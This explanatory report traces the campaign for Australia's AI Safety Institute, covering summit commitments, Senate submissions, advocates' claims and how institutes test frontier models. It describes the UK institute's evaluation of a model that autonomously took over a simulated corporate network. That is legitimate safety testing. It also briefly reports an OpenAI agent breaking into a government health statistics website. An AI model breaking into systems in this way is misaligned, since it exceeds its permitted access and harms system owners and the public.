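# The campaign for an Australian AI Safety Institute and its announcement in 2025

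## What an AI safety institute is and how Australia makes AI policy

Australia's AI Safety Institute, a team in the federal industry department, tests advanced AI models and advises ministers and regulators on their risks. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced it on 25 November 2025. Several groups have since claimed credit for the institute, and their claims differ.

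Charlton told reporters that the government was delivering on a commitment from the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 (Ayres 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). The campaign group Australians for AI Safety, in *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), agreed that ministers were keeping their commitments, but added that ministers were responding to calls from the AI safety community going back to 2023. ACS Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, noted that the Business Council of Australia and the national academy of engineering had also asked for an institute. Startup Daily, in *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025), reported that the governing Labor Party had promised the institute before the last election. More than one of these accounts can be true, since a government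 may make a commitment at a summit and still need pressure before it funds it.

### What an institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and failures. Such institutes have existed only since November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the earliest ones and found that they were government bodies with technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. They do research, help write standards and work with foreign counterparts. Most of this work involves evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do in areas such as cyber attack or chemical and biological misuse.

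In April 2026, for example, the British institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had announced on 7 April.

The British team first needed access to the model, which it got early, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Developers usually give this kind of access by agreement. The team's American counterpart signs written agreements with developers, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Companies have a reason to agree even where no law requires them to. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government probably helps an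 institute negotiate, because a developer that refuses risks stricter enforcement later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute tested the model. The evaluators began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines, so the team had also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the team estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

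The model succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The evaluators judged that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so they could not say how it would do against a well-defended target. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

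Finally, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to apply security updates regularly, control access to their systems, configure them securely and keep full logs, and directed them to a government scheme that helps with these basics. It did not order Anthropic to do anything. Australia's AI Safety Institute mostly advises others within government, and describes its job as giving technical information to the regulators and agencies that deal with AI harms.

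### How an institute differs from a regulator

An AI safety institute tests AI systems and gives advice, but unlike a regulator, it cannot compel a company to act or penalise it for failing to. Governments had practical reasons for not giving the first institutes these powers. Araujo and colleagues think a small expert body without them can move faster, follow less procedure and attract fewer political fights. However, such a body depends on the companies it tests, and the same researchers report critics' worry that closeness to industry could affect an institute's impartiality.

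A government can also give both jobs to one body. The European Union's AI Office evaluates advanced models, as an institute would, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out this difference.

Australia has chosen to have two separate bodies, though the second is still only proposed. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed an AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics website in June. The regulator would work alongside the Institute and could impose significant penalties, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the government has yet to detail the penalties. So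 (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six standards for AI companies, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to the government and permitting independent assessment of their models. At present, an Australian evaluator needs the developer's permission to look inside a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Under the proposed standards, a developer that refused an independent assessment could be fined.

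The original announcement left unclear whether the Institute would be a regulator. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Some of the press took this at face value. Dudley-Nicholson (2025), in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, reported that the new body would make sure businesses did not break the rules. Yet most of the ministers' release describes assessing, advising and coordinating, and Charlton spoke of the Institute "working directly with regulators", which suggests that it would not be one itself.

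### The institutes that came before

Britain developed the safety institute model in stages. In April 2023 its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced systems. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the science and technology ministry and does a great deal of testing itself. Araujo and colleagues found that by October 2024 it was the only one of the first three institutes to have published significant work on actual evaluations.

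The United States announced its own institute in the same month as Britain and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The placement suits the institute's work, which has leaned towards guidelines and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024 with an institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. The Japanese institute said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations.

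Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, which has a wider scope than the British or American body and so, as the Centre for Future Generations observes, has to balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI. Canada's deputy prime minister announced funding for an institute in April 2024, but Araujo and colleagues could find no public update on it by that October. Hammond-Errey, a technology and security analyst writing for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, nevertheless included Canada when she listed the countries that had an institute in September 2024, and she noted that Australia had none.

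When Australians began asking for an AI safety institute, the term could mean a large in-house laboratory like Britain's, a standards office, or an existing centre with a new name, so advocates had to specify which kind they wanted.

Britain and America then dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributes the new name to a sharper focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. The American renaming was more openly political. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US institute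 would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and the department also tasked the centre with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre stayed within NIST, though, and kept testing models under voluntary agreements with developers.

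Australia chose the name "AI Safety Institute" nine months after Britain had dropped it and nearly six months after the United States had. The body through which these institutes cooperate was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when Ayres and Charlton made their announcement, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Who makes AI policy in Australia

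No single Australian ministry or law covers AI. Existing general laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination apply to it, and different ministers are responsible for them. In July 2026, six ministers and assistant ministers put their names to a release setting out the government's priorities for consumer safety in AI (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). Until that month, the government had added mainly voluntary instruments to these laws, beginning with a set of ethics principles in 2019, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026).

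The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department) comes closest to being responsible for all of AI policy. It designed the Institute and houses it. The department has released some internal papers on this work under freedom of information law, with many passages blacked out. One of them, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), is a ministerial submission, the standard form in which Australian officials put a matter to their minister. In it, officials asked Ayres to note their approach to setting up the Institute. The head of the Technology and Digital Policy Division cleared the submission on 24 November 2025, the day before the announcement. By then the department was well advanced in planning the Institute's structure, computer systems and recruitment, but it expected the buying and hiring to take several more months. It had consulted the National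 AI Centre and two of its own corporate divisions on the submission.

The National AI Centre, also part of the department, promotes the adoption of AI, while another team in the department examines its risks. The Centre gives businesses guidance on using AI responsibly and is supposed to turn the Institute's findings into practical advice for companies and the public. It hosted National AI Week, during which Ayres and Charlton announced the Institute.

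Ed Husic was industry minister until May 2025. In September 2024 he released a voluntary safety standard for businesses and a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails, which are legally binding duties for high-risk AI. The Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks, until 4 October, to comment on the guardrails. Advocates wanted them set out in a standalone Australian AI Act, and Husic kept arguing for one after he lost his job. Tim Ayres, a senator and former manufacturing union official who is also minister for science, succeeded him. The government set the guardrails aside in 2025, some months after the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended against them in an interim report. Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, works with Ayres, and the two presented the Institute together.

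The Prime Minister's department has had a larger role in AI policy since July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced binding national standards, at first mostly about data centres and copyright, and a new Office of AI to advance them. The office coordinates the work across agencies and helps draft the legislation, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* (2026).

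Much of the public record on funding and staffing comes from the mid-year budget update and Senate estimates hearings. The update, formally the Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook (MYEFO), is the December statement in which the government revises its budget. The 2025 update funded the Institute. When a journalist asked Ayres in November how much the Institute would get, he left the answer to that update. At Senate estimates, senators question ministers and officials about spending and administration.

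Outside government, the campaign for an institute ran largely through Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity led by Greg Sadler that works on large-scale risks. Good Ancestors coordinated joint letters and submissions with researchers and other supporters under the name Australians for AI Safety. Sadler speaks for both, so their statements are not fully independent of each other. University researchers gave the campaign much of its scientific credibility. According to ACS Information Age, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had said that Australia "desperately" needed an institute. Michael Noetel and Alexander Saeri of the University of Queensland pressed for a body that would concentrate on frontier AI. The Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the Institute for other reasons. It had been campaigning about AI disrupting jobs and AI developers taking creative work,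 and it saw the Institute as a first step towards making AI models, including foreign ones, follow Australian law.

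## The first calls and the summit declarations, 2023 to May 2024

The campaign grew out of a government consultation on AI regulation. On 1 June 2023 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, released a discussion paper on how Australia should govern AI, together with a report from the Chief Scientist. He presented the two papers in the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI* as the start of a discussion about safeguards. The public had until 26 July to respond, and the government later extended the deadline to 4 August.

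On the morning of the launch, the television presenter David Koch read Husic a new statement in which leading AI experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Koch asked what regulation Australia needed, and then what AI could do. In the Australian Government's *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Husic answered by talking about automated decisions and gave the example of Robodebt, a federal scheme that had used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. He did not mention extinction. The omission proves little by itself, because this was a few minutes of breakfast television, but people who read the discussion paper found the same omission there.

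### What the July 2023 letter asked for

Australians for AI Safety launched in July 2023 with an open letter to Husic. The signatories asked him for four things:

- to recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI (existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival)
- to address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside the known ones
- to work with other countries on international governance
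- to support research into AI safety.

The list does not include an institute. The nearest item is support for research. Australians for AI Safety's press release accompanying the letter, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, makes clear that this meant research in Australian universities. More university funding would not have given anyone in government the job of testing models.

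The press release comes closer to calling for an institute. The campaigners pointed out that Singapore had set up a foundation to develop AI testing tools, that a European centre was running technical tests on algorithms, and that Britain and others had proposals for similar government labs. Australia, they added, was "yet to propose a national lab of this kind". They were complaining that Australia was falling behind, but they did not make a lab their fifth request. In 2025 the campaign said that ministers were responding to calls going back to 2023. That was true of calls for action on AI risk, but the campaign's first joint letter had not called for an institute.

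The campaigners opened the press release with a complaint about Husic. Greg Sadler, the campaign's spokesperson, said the minister kept ignoring the possibility of catastrophic or existential harm and had dismissed it as "darkly negative". Sadler contrasted Husic with António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who had said in June that the world must take warnings of such harm seriously. He said the signatories were not alarmist and only wanted AI safety to be "part of the mix". Another signatory, Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University, wanted regulation to force AI labs to be more transparent.

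The campaigners quoted only two words from Husic and did not say when he had used them. Mulheron (2023) repeated the phrase in a 21 July report for the radio programme The Wire, but the wording was so close to the press release that the report hardly counts as separate evidence. The complaint about the discussion paper is easier to support, because a group outside the campaign also made it.

### Early requests for a lab or a technical body

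That group was the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research institute that later worked with the AI Safety Institute. In its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) objected that the discussion paper did not acknowledge the risks of frontier models. The discussion paper proposed sorting AI systems into risk tiers by how people would use them and attaching a preset list of controls to each tier. McCalman and colleagues thought this would work badly even for ordinary AI, because a system can carry a high risk of unfair discrimination but a low risk of spreading misinformation, and a single risk level would not show that difference.

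McCalman and colleagues had a deeper objection to regulating frontier models by their use. A face recognition system can only go wrong at recognising faces, so a regulator can control the risk by controlling the use. A frontier model gains abilities as its developer trains it with more computing power, and the developer cannot predict which abilities will appear or be sure of finding them before release. The danger is therefore in the model before anyone chooses a use for it. They concluded that Australia should regulate the development of such models and put the burden of proof on developers, as it does for makers of medicines.

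They also recommended a government body with technical expertise. It would help existing regulators deal with AI, advise the government as the technology changed, and create and possibly enforce rules for developing frontier models. Apart from the rule-making, this is close to the Institute the government announced two years later.

Good Ancestors, the charity behind the campaign, asked for more in its own name than it had in the joint letter. *Safe and Responsible AI*, Good Ancestors Policy's summary of its submission, lists "an Australian AI lab to assess and build safe AI models". Assessing models is work for a safety institute, but the Australian Institute does not build them. Good Ancestors Policy's later submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), did not ask for a lab that builds models. It urged the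 state to work with other governments on a national AI safety laboratory, and to use it to keep checking the AI in use in the state. The inquiry received the submission on 18 October, before Britain had opened its own institute.

At least one individual submission to the federal consultation asked for an AI Commission to lead on policy and a separate national laboratory to monitor deployed systems. Yanni Kyriacos, a Sydney organiser who had signed the July letter, later told politicians that the group had called for an "AI Commission (or similar body)". The letter's four requests do not include one, so Kyriacos was probably thinking of the submissions. In 2023, people in and around the campaign wanted some kind of public body, but they had not agreed on which kind or jointly demanded one.

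The campaign's most direct effect that year was probably to get more people to write in. Good Ancestors ran workshops around the country and online to help people prepare submissions, and about 50 people had attended by the time the letter came out. Roughly three-quarters of those who gave feedback said they were likely to make a submission, and about 70% said they probably would not have done so without the workshop. According to the Australian Government, the consultation drew over 500 submissions, just over a fifth of them from individuals. If the feedback was typical and people did what they intended, the workshops up to then added about 25 submissions, roughly a quarter of all those from individuals. The true figure could easily be lower, since people often don't do what they intend, or higher, since at least one more workshop was still to come.

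### Bletchley and the interim response

In November 2023 Husic and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, represented Australia at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Australia signed the summit's declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade quoted the signatories' statement that AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The government signed less than four months after the campaigners accused it of refusing to recognise catastrophic risk.

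Husic was more restrained. In the Australian Government's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, he did not mention catastrophe. He spoke of "real and understandable concerns" and said safety had to be built in from the start, but he also talked about predicting bushfires and detecting disease early.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed who should test frontier models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, including Australia, along with the European Union and the main AI companies. The governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders tested these models, and the UK Government reported a "shared ambition to invest in public sector capacity for testing and other safety research". For Australia, this meant working with the institute Britain was setting up. In his release, Husic promised to share expertise and knowledge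 with it but did not mention an Australian counterpart.

Kyriacos read more into the summit, writing to politicians afterwards that the government had to follow through on a commitment at Bletchley "to create a national or regional AI safety body". An ambition to invest in testing capacity falls well short of that, because a government could meet it with research grants or a few new staff in an existing agency. The lobbying may still have had some effect. When Kyriacos posted the email online, a reader replied that it was "really cool" to have got the assistant defence minister interested in an institute. But this is a third party's passing remark, and it doesn't show what the assistant minister did about it.

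On 17 January 2024, the Australian Government published its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Its tone had clearly changed since the discussion paper. The government now accepted that existing rules did not sufficiently address the risks of frontier models, and said it would consider specific obligations for those who develop and deploy them. Its guiding principles included global action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI", alongside nearer-term risks to individuals and institutions.

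The government had now granted three of the letter's four requests on paper. It recognised the extreme risks, discussed them alongside the familiar ones and promised to work on them with other countries. It offered no new money for safety research, which was the fourth request. The document lists $75.7 million of AI funding from the 2023–24 budget, for helping small businesses adopt AI, expanding the National AI Centre and training graduates.

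It is hard to say how much of this the letter achieved. The government attributed its conclusions to the submissions, to work across government and to discussions such as the Bletchley summit. The summit alone could account for most of the new language, since by January ministers had already signed a declaration with much the same content. But the submissions had some influence, because the government reported that many of them had raised the dangers of frontier models.

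The government did much less about institutions. Many submissions had recommended an expert body to advise regulators and policymakers. The department set up a temporary advisory group to help design the guardrails, and said only that it might consider a permanent body in future. It noted that Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes and that Singapore had agreed to build evaluation tools with Britain, but it announced nothing similar for Australia.

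### What Australia agreed to in Seoul

The follow-up summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its texts do not show that Australia committed itself to an institute, although both ministers and advocates later said it had done so there.

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces all three documents that Australia agreed to. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day of the summit, with a Statement of Intent on safety science annexed to it. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a separate statement on the second day.

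In the declaration's fourth clause, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", including supervisory bodies. They also "strive to promote cooperation" between these organisations.

The leaders supported work already under way, and in May 2024 Australia had no public plan for an institute. Because the wording is "and/or", a country with a research programme or some other relevant institution fits the clause as well as a country with an institute. The leaders set no deadline, budget or minimum size, and nobody could have enforced the clause because a declaration of this kind is not a treaty.

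The Statement of Intent is no firmer. It "commends" the work of creating or expanding public institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes", that do safety research, testing or guidance. It says cooperation "may include" steps such as sharing information about models and exchanging evaluations, and it expresses a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The ministers were equally flexible on the second day, when they wrote of cooperating through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". This wording evidently allowed for governments that had no institute and might not want one.

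The stronger reading has some support, because the point of the summit was to connect institutes with each other. The UK Government, which co-hosted the summit, said in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* that the agreement would help establish a network of "publicly backed AI Safety Institutes". A country that joined such a network might be expected to contribute an institute of its own.

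But Australia planned to join the network without an institute of its own. In its account of the summit, the Australian Government (2024) said it would join "with the Department coordinating activities across our AI ecosystem" and would soon explain how Australian experts could take part. At that point the government seems to have seen its contribution as a group of existing researchers with the department as their contact point.

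Advocates soon made the commitment sound firmer than it was. In *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, published in August 2024, Australians for AI Safety said that participants had "committed to" creating or expanding AI safety institutes. The group quoted the words about institutes but left out the rest of the list, so readers would not know that research programmes also counted. It also dated the commitment to 24 May, when the department published the texts, rather than 21 May, when the leaders adopted the declaration.

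By May 2025 the campaign was also citing a promise by Husic. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) states that he "promised at the Seoul AI Summit that Australia would create an AI Safety Institute". The campaigners did not quote him to support this, and their own earlier release makes the claim doubtful. In August 2024, three months after the summit, they had complained that Husic "has not said how Australia will approach the issue". If he had publicly promised an institute in Seoul, they would have had good reason to hold him to it then. The department's account of the summit does not mention such a promise either. Most likely, the campaigners took Australia's signature as a promise and attributed it to the minister responsible.

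The government eventually adopted the strong reading. At the press conference in November 2025, Charlton and Ayres both spoke of a commitment made in Seoul, and Ayres said Australia had "signed up to" the Institute there. The two ministers may have known of private assurances that Australia gave, but they also had an obvious reason to present a new spending measure as a promise kept. Their statements are good evidence of how the government saw Seoul by late 2025, but much weaker evidence of what it had agreed to eighteen months earlier.

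### Was Australia the only signatory without an institute?

One of the campaign's best-known lines, including around the 2025 election, compared Australia with the other Seoul signatories. In the May 2025 release, the campaigners wrote, "Every Seoul-signatory except Australia has delivered on the commitment." They presumably meant the signatories of the leaders' declaration, since the ministers' statement had many more, including Chile, Nigeria and Rwanda.

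Besides Australia, the parties to the leaders' declaration were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Australia was not the only party without an institute in September 2024, when Hammond-Errey wrote that France, Germany, Italy and South Korea also supported the network but had yet to set up institutes. That count depends on what qualifies as an institute, since TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* had reported in May that South Korea and France, along with Singapore, had already formed "similar research facilities".

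The claim became more accurate over the following months. Canada and South Korea launched institutes in November 2024, and in early 2025 France announced a national body for evaluating AI. The campaigners did not name an institute in Germany or Italy, the remaining two countries, and Hammond-Errey had listed both as lacking one eight months before.

Germany and Italy could be counted as covered by the EU's AI Office, but one body would then stand in for several signatories, because the European Union signed the declaration in its own right alongside three of its member states. This reading also assumes that something other than a national institute can satisfy the declaration. The text allows that, but the Australian government could then have pointed to its own expert advisory group or the National AI Centre. Neither tested frontier models, so the comparison still had some force.

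More accurately, by May 2025 Australia was the only party to the declaration that had neither its own institute nor a share in the EU's AI Office. The simpler claim, that Australia was the only signatory without an institute, spread more widely. InnovationAus' *Australia to Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) repeated it without qualification shortly before the government announced the Institute.

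## Submissions to the Senate and the Treasury, mid-2024 to January 2025

The campaign gained an audience in parliament on 26 March 2024, when the Senate appointed a select committee, a temporary committee with a single subject, to examine how Australia was adopting AI, the risks, and how other countries were dealing with them. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired it. The other members included David Shoebridge of the Greens, the independent David Pocock, and James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the Coalition, the conservative opposition. According to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings between May and September.

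### The experts ask for an institute

More than 40 Australian AI experts signed a joint submission from Australians for AI Safety, and this time they asked for an AI safety institute. The group's August release quoted their reasons. They said Australia was not yet able to learn from or contribute to the growing international work on AI safety, and that it had to take part to gain AI's economic and social benefits. They also wrote that people often learn safety lessons only after something goes wrong, and that with systems that might match or surpass human abilities, "we cannot afford for that to be the case". The campaign publicised the number of signatories but not their names, and devoted most of the release to witnesses from the committee's August hearing.

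Good Ancestors sent the senators a separate submission, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, about how to set up such an institute. The charity proposed that the institute evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on the safety of frontier AI and work with international peers. A year earlier, Good Ancestors had wanted a lab that would build safe models as well as assess them. It had now dropped the model-building, probably the most expensive part, which left a proposal close to the British institute. The charity also asked the government to change Australia's biosecurity import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, which could be done without an institute.

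Greg Sadler told the senators on 16 August that he wanted an institute "on the UK model". In testimony quoted in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024), he praised the National AI Centre but said that its work on adoption competed with safety. He therefore argued for a new body rather than a few safety specialists in the existing one.

The campaign probably became more specific because there were now institutes to copy. In 2023 campaigners could only point to foreign proposals and a few testing projects. By August 2024 witnesses could tell senators what Canada and Britain were spending on their institutes, and Pocock replied, "That seems very doable to me." He also complained that Husic kept creating temporary expert groups instead of a lasting institute.

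Microsoft also supported the idea. Lee Hickin, its AI policy lead for Asia, told the committee that Australia had world-leading researchers and could join the other institutes in a network devoted to "learning, development and skills". Such an institute would have had no power over Microsoft, so it was easier for a technology company to support than a new law.

Other witnesses and submitters wanted different bodies. The Kingston AI Group, a group of AI professors, proposed an audit body that would hold AI companies to their statements about their products, much as regulators do for food, and would cover both government and business. According to the Australian Senate committee, supporters of some body to oversee AI included the consulting firm Infosys and a national research centre on automated decision-making. The committee discussed the audit proposals in separate paragraphs but mentioned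 an AI safety institute only in passing, as an example of an oversight body, citing only Sadler's testimony.

### An institute as the start of an export industry

Soroush Pour is the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, which tests frontier models for AI developers and governments, partly by red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He warned the senators that the next generation of models could pose grave risks to public safety. He also made a commercial case for an institute, saying that Australian businesses and researchers had world-leading skills but too little government support, and that an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry".

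Australians for AI Safety supported this with a forecast that AI assurance, or checking that AI is safe, could be worth US$276 billion worldwide by the end of the decade. A 1% share would earn Australian firms about US$2.8 billion a year, but nothing in the forecast supports their winning 1% or any other share. Harmony Intelligence's competitors in Britain and the United States would also have institutes nearby, and those institutes had started earlier.

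A government team also doesn't export anything itself, but it could help local companies by buying their tests, training people who later join them, or making Australian evaluations better known abroad. These effects are plausible, but they depend on the institute hiring outside firms rather than doing everything in-house. Pour had an interest in the outcome, since his company sells the service that such an institute might buy. In January 2025 Good Ancestors added that Australia already had expertise in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity. This is a better argument than the size of the market, because it at least suggests why buyers might choose Australians. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, used the same argument in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) to ask for A$100 million a year.

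### The guardrails proposal

Meanwhile, in September 2024, Husic proposed ten mandatory guardrails for companies that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. They would have to test their systems before and after release, be open about how they built and used them, and take responsibility for managing the risks. The proposals paper also asked whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk.

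Husic asked the public to choose between three ways of putting the guardrails into law. The government could write them into existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law that would set common definitions and duties and amend existing laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The government set the whole proposal aside in 2025, but in late 2024 it was the main item in Australian AI policy. The campaigners worked on it too, and Effective Altruism Sydney's *Help Shape Australia's AI Laws* advertised a workshop with Sadler for people who wanted to write submissions.

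The guardrails would not have replaced an institute, because they would have made companies test their own systems, and someone in government would still have needed the skill to judge those tests. The 2024–25 budget did little to supply that skill. It set aside A$39.9 million over five years for AI policy and adoption, including A$21.6 million to bring the National AI Centre into the department and A$11.5 million for the department's analysis and coordination. It also provided for a permanent advisory body to follow the temporary expert group, so Pocock's complaint about temporary groups was not quite fair. However, the new body's job was to give advice, and the plan did not include testing models.

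Officials were nonetheless in contact with researchers working on frontier risks. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, opened the first Australian AI Safety Forum, held at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 November, according to the Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024). Researchers, policymakers and people from industry met there to discuss an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

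### A founding member without an institute

Two weeks later Australia became a founding member of the international network, which held its first meeting in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November. The United States chaired the network, and the other members were Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

Australia could join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes because its members had defined themselves broadly. The network's mission statement (2024) described them as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety and evaluation. After the Seoul summit, the government had said that the department would coordinate Australia's part in the network, so the department was presumably Australia's "office". The US Department of Commerce described the people attending for the member governments as technical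 experts.

Australia's membership of the network made it easy to assume that the country already had an institute. TIME listed an Australian institute among those that had signed the joint statement, a year before the government announced one. Australia kept its seat without an institute. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, named Germany and Italy as potential members at the time of the Seoul summit, but neither was among the ten that met in San Francisco.

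The experts had told the Senate that Australia was not in a position to contribute to global safety work. After November, that claim was harder to maintain without qualification. Australia did not yet have an institute, but it and Canada led work on a research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content. Australians also took part in the network's third joint testing exercise, which covered AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). One half dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other with cybersecurity. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits the technical work to four outside organisations: Data61 (the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO), the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and the AI institute at the University of New South Wales.

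So Australia could take part in shared tests by borrowing researchers. But in August Sadler had asked for something closer to a team that a minister could call when a developer releases a worrying model, and borrowing researchers does not provide one.

### What the senators recommended

The committee published its final report in late November 2024. It made 13 recommendations, and none of them was for an AI safety institute.

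The senators preferred the third of Husic's options, a dedicated law for the whole economy. They rejected the sector-by-sector approach because they expected it to leave gaps and inconsistencies. They also wanted the law to name general-purpose models, such as large language models, as high-risk. Most of the remaining recommendations dealt with workers, copyright, automated decisions, data centres and support for the local industry. The senators asked for only one new body, which would monitor automated decisions in government services. The Robodebt royal commission had already recommended such a body.

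The result was good for advocates of an Australian AI Act but poor for advocates of an institute. The senators warned that frontier AI models might be able to design chemical weapons, and they relied on Good Ancestors' submission to explain what Australia had agreed to at Bletchley. But they treated the danger as a reason to regulate, and did not say who in government would test the models. Their survey of policy in seven foreign jurisdictions covers Britain, the United States and Singapore but does not mention the safety institutes that all three had by then.

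Only Pocock took up the idea. He agreed with the committee's recommendations but thought some should go "further, faster". In his additional comments, he recommended that the government fund a "national AI safety centre" in the next federal budget, and the only testimony he quoted in support was Sadler's. This is clear evidence that the campaign persuaded a senator, but Pocock was an independent and could not commit the government to any spending.

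In their *Dissenting report*, the Coalition's two members, McGrath and Reynolds, called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace", but wanted an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that changes to existing laws could not. They did not propose an institute as an alternative. The campaign later wrote in *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, that "neither major party took a position" on Pocock's proposal.

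The government replied to the committee sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. By then it had announced the Institute, and it responded to Pocock's recommendation by describing the Institute (Australian Government, 2026). Because the reply came after the decision, it is not evidence that the recommendation caused the decision.

### The economic case put to the Treasury

In January 2025 Good Ancestors asked the Treasury to fund an institute, using the public submission process that the department runs each year before it writes the budget. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* presents an institute as an economic investment and gives five reasons to fund one. The first three are about the economic value of AI, the market for assurance and the public trust needed for adoption. The fourth is catastrophic risk, and the fifth is Australia's international commitments. Catastrophic risk had come first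 in the 2023 letter to Husic.

The economic argument has four steps:

1. Australians are more worried about AI safety than people in any other country, with 69% expressing concern.
2. Distrust is the main thing holding back the adoption of AI.
3. Slow adoption is expensive. Good Ancestors cites the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, which found that fast adoption would be worth 156% more per year by 2030 than slow adoption.
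4. An institute would address the public's concerns, so people and businesses would adopt AI faster and the country would earn more.

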